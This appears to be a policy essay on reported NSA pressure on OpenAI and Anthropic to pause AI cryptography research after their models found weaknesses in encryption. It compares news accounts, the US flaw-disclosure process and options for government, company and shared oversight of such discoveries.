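The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google had also reported unexpectedly fast progress. He writes that the private talks began in the summer, that officials feared China might steal the work, and that it is unclear whether every company complied. But Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cites a Reuters report that all three companies had paused.

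The NSA was weighing permanent restrictions, according to two unnamed people cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). These included requiring security clearances for researchers and giving the government a "first look" at findings.

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on December 8 the NSA disputed the accounts of a requested pause. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since officials who asked a company to move its research into a small team might not call that a pause.

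| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview weakened HAWK and a shortened AES | Anthropic, with papers and code | Established |
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Both companies, US agencies and British officials | Established, but the details are secret |
| The weaknesses affect RSA or elliptic curves, the main methods behind secure websites | Cloudflare's chief executive, who advised people to assume so; outside experts' inferences | Plausible but unconfirmed |
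| The NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed people in several news reports | Reported; the NSA disputes it |
| The companies stopped work | Unnamed people | Reports conflict |
| The government will require clearances and a first look | Unnamed people | A reported proposal |

### Who could check either side?

The companies judged the weaknesses serious enough to hide but not an emergency. If the reports are right, the NSA judged that more research would be too dangerous without its involvement. The public has to take both judgements on trust.

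British officials have confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists. This is some reassurance, although they work closely with the NSA and may have relied on it. NIST, the US standards body responsible for civilian cryptography, has not named any affected methods. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian understands that the outside cryptographers who know the details have had to promise secrecy. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA.

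A company can prove a secret result without revealing it. If an attack already works in practice, the company can solve a public challenge, such as finding the secret key behind a number that nobody else has cracked. For a theoretical attack, it could use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without showing them why. Google did this in March 2026, when it proved that it had a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to attack elliptic curves but withheld the design. Such a proof would settle whether the mathematics is right, but somebody independent still has to see the reasoning to judge whether secrecy is wise.

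On the government's side, the intelligence committees of Congress and the NSA's inspector general could demand to see what the agency asked for. Courts would find it harder, because an informal request may leave no order to appeal. The NSA could help by putting any such request in writing, with an end date. Both sides should also record who knew of the findings and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply during the week of warnings, so anyone who had known since the summer held valuable information.

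One idea under discussion would limit how far commercial AI users can search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. This would leave fewer people able to check those algorithms, since university cryptographers are commercial users too. Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding similar safeguards, but they could exempt vetted academics.

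The NSA's record gives outsiders reasons for both trust and suspicion. In the 1970s it helped IBM strengthen an American encryption standard against a method of attack that academics did not rediscover until about 1990. Many cryptographers had wrongly suspected the agency of sabotaging the standard. But documents leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted a weakness in a later standard for generating random numbers. Researchers had pointed out the possible back door in 2007, and NIST did not withdraw the method until 2014.

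### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, argued in Fortune on December 4 for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement, and her position served their interests. But Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that independent experts also think controls on research would harm national security.

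The disagreement depends largely on how an adversary would get the method. A pause helps if Chinese researchers would otherwise steal the method from an American company, because it leaves them less to steal. If they would find it themselves, a pause only deprives defenders of a warning. Independent discovery looks realistic, since two companies found weaknesses separately and open models are not far behind.

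A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps to compare the benefits. Secrets are at risk if

x + y > z

where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the owner needs to move to new cryptography, and z is how many years pass before an adversary can break the old kind. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs three years to switch is exposed if anyone breaks its current method within 23 years. A six-month pause adds at most half a year to z. The companies' discovery has already taken several years off y for their own systems, and perhaps for other people's.

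However, the NSA's position is stronger now than it was in the summer, because everyone has heard the warning. Further attacks on the old methods would add less to that warning but would still give thieves more to steal. Any restriction should exempt research on the new methods, though. HAWK's weakness came to light before anyone relied on it, and a similar flaw in a post-quantum standard would be far worse if it emerged after the world had switched.

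### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Cooperation over cryptography followed a bitter dispute between Anthropic and another part of the government. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic did not allow the military to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to change its position in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage or spying.

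The Pentagon had a serious argument that an elected government should decide how its armed forces act within the law. The objection to Musk's choice over Crimea applies equally to a software supplier's choices. But the Pentagon could have acted on that argument by buying from someone else. The designation went further by putting pressure on military contractors to drop Anthropic.

Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. PYMNTS's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Agree to US Government Oversight of New AI Models* (2026) reports that the two sides were still in court in early May and that a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools was under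 way. Although there was no final ruling, the company had received a hearing before an independent judge within weeks.

The White House resisted Anthropic's plans to give more organisations access to Mythos. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that officials cited security, and that some worried Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. Security is a legitimate reason, but the worry about computing power is a conflict of interest, because the government would be helping to decide who else gets a model while competing with them for the computing power to run it. Anthropic gave many more organisations access in June, so either the resistance had ended or it did not bind the company.

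These disputes also show that "the government" is several actors. While the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a danger that spring, senior officials at the White House and the Treasury were taking a close interest in Mythos.

### The case for state control

A government can legally require every AI developer to secure its model weights, while even a careful company can secure only its own. Legislators can limit the government's authority, and judges can enforce those limits.

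Governments also know things that companies don't. The NSA may know which weaknesses a foreign service is already exploiting, and that could affect whether a company should publish. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency able to test the best models rigorously and handle an encryption crisis.

The America First Policy Institute also argues that if a foreign power steals a company's undisclosed model before the US government has access to it, the thief will have better attack tools than the people who protect American networks. The institute proposes extending the voluntary tests to such models, requiring access as soon as a model matches the company's best, or requiring regular reports, perhaps monthly. Reports would give officials much of the warning that access would, without creating another copy to steal. The Commerce Department's testing centre has already completed more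 than 40 evaluations since 2024, some of them of unreleased models.

The strongest point in favour is elected oversight, since voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company.

### The case against

Voters can judge only the government actions they hear about. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He likens the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of the government's handling of encryption. The June executive order gives officials no power to block a launch, and its testing framework is unpublished. If his report is right, companies have been yielding to pressure that the public cannot trace to any law.

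A government also has leverage over developers that is unrelated to safety, because it buys software, grants licences, controls exports and investigates companies. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may hesitate to refuse a request to help it spy on journalists, especially since the Pentagon dispute showed that refusing can harm a developer.

State control could also concentrate power further. When three companies offer rival models, a customer refused by one can try another. If one agency decides for all three, a single official's agreement may be enough, and that official may answer to a president who also commands the army and the police. This is a danger in any country, but it is worse where courts and elections are weak.

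An elected government is also accountable only to its own voters. If the US government, rather than Anthropic, had decided when ENISA got Mythos, Europeans would still have had no vote on the decision.

### How American agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw

The US government already has a procedure for one of these decisions. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies that learn of an unknown software flaw decide whether to tell the maker or keep it for spying and attacks. The White House published the current rules in November 2017:

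1. The agency that finds or buys the flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day, and they have five to say whether they have an interest.
3. Specialists weigh how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and how useful it is for intelligence.
4. If they can't agree, a board from ten departments and agencies votes. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
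5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker, within seven working days where possible. If it is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again within a year.

The rules presume that disclosure is usually in the national interest, and they give civilian departments such as Commerce a role. But Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy. It has no outside members, its secretariat belongs to an agency that uses flaws, and contracts with sellers or foreign partners can keep a flaw out of the process. The public also learns little. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years, but did not say how many it kept secret.

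Governments can cause serious harm by keeping software flaws secret. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for years and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, but many machines still lacked it in May, when the WannaCry attack exploited the flaw and disrupted British hospitals.

Keeping a flaw secret is less risky if nobody else is likely to find it. A 2017 RAND study of more than 200 zero-days, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. At that rate, others would have found about a quarter of it after five years. The estimate is probably far too low now, because several developers can search the same code with similar AI models. Governments should therefore reconsider old decisions to keep flaws secret.

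### Could a company run its own version?

One advantage a company has over the NSA is that it has no lawful spying mission that benefits from unfixed flaws. It mainly has to decide whom to tell about a flaw, in what order and how soon. But it has other interests, such as pleasing large customers or timing an announcement for publicity, so outside members would be useful.

They could include a cryptographer, an open-source maintainer, someone who runs computer systems for a hospital or utility, and at least one person from outside the company's home country. They would need fixed terms, access to the technical details and a majority of the votes. Meta offers a partial precedent. Since 2020 it has let an outside Oversight Board make binding decisions on whether particular posts stay up, though Meta still sets the general rules.

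Such a panel could not discuss every flaw, because Anthropic's models find hundreds of serious ones. The panel should set the ordinary rules and review only exceptions: a flaw withheld for more than 90 days, a flaw that a government learns about before the maintainer does, or a cryptographic weakness with no quick fix. Once it was safe, the panel could publish how many exceptions it allowed and why.

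A government might still tell the company to keep something from the panel. American classification rules mostly cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, which gives a company some room to consult outsiders about its own research. If the NSA required clearances and close coordination, it might gain enough control over the research to classify the results. The company should settle the panel's access before accepting such terms.

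### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who can act alone | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private control with audit | The company's executives | Fast decisions by people who know the model | The auditor often arrives after the decision and can't reverse it |
| State control | The agency in charge, or the head of government | Legal authority and secret intelligence | Secrecy, and power over every company at once |
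| Consent from several bodies | Nobody | One body's mistake or abuse is not enough to cause harm | Delay, and harm when the bodies wrongly refuse |
| Wide release | Anyone | Nobody can shut defenders out, and many people can check the model | Attackers get it too, and nobody can take it back |

Wide release makes sense for abilities that open models already have, because restricting them mostly inconveniences honest users. Widely releasing a new way to break common encryption would be reckless, because the affected systems could not be patched quickly.

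The value of shared consent depends on the voting rule. Suppose three bodies each wrongly approve 10% of harmful requests and wrongly refuse 10% of good ones, and make their mistakes independently. If all three must agree, they approve only 0.1% of harmful requests but refuse about 27% of good ones. If only two must agree, both error rates are 2.8%, compared with 10% for one body deciding alone. Unanimity therefore suits actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing weights, and a majority suits most others.

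Having several bodies provide oversight helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Anthropic, a congressional committee and a panel of cryptographers are a weak check on the NSA if all three know only what it has told them. Each needs its own experts and direct access to the evidence.

For most admissions and for stopping an attack in progress, private control with a good audit is probably best, because speed matters and a mistake can be corrected the next day. The state should set binding security rules, and its intelligence agencies should warn companies about threats that only the agencies can see. Shared consent is best suited to long cutoffs and long secrets. For example, a cryptographic weakness could stay secret for 90 days by default. After that, it would stay secret only if two of three bodies (the company, NIST and a panel of independent cryptographers) voted to renew the secrecy.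 The NSA could give evidence to all three but would not vote.
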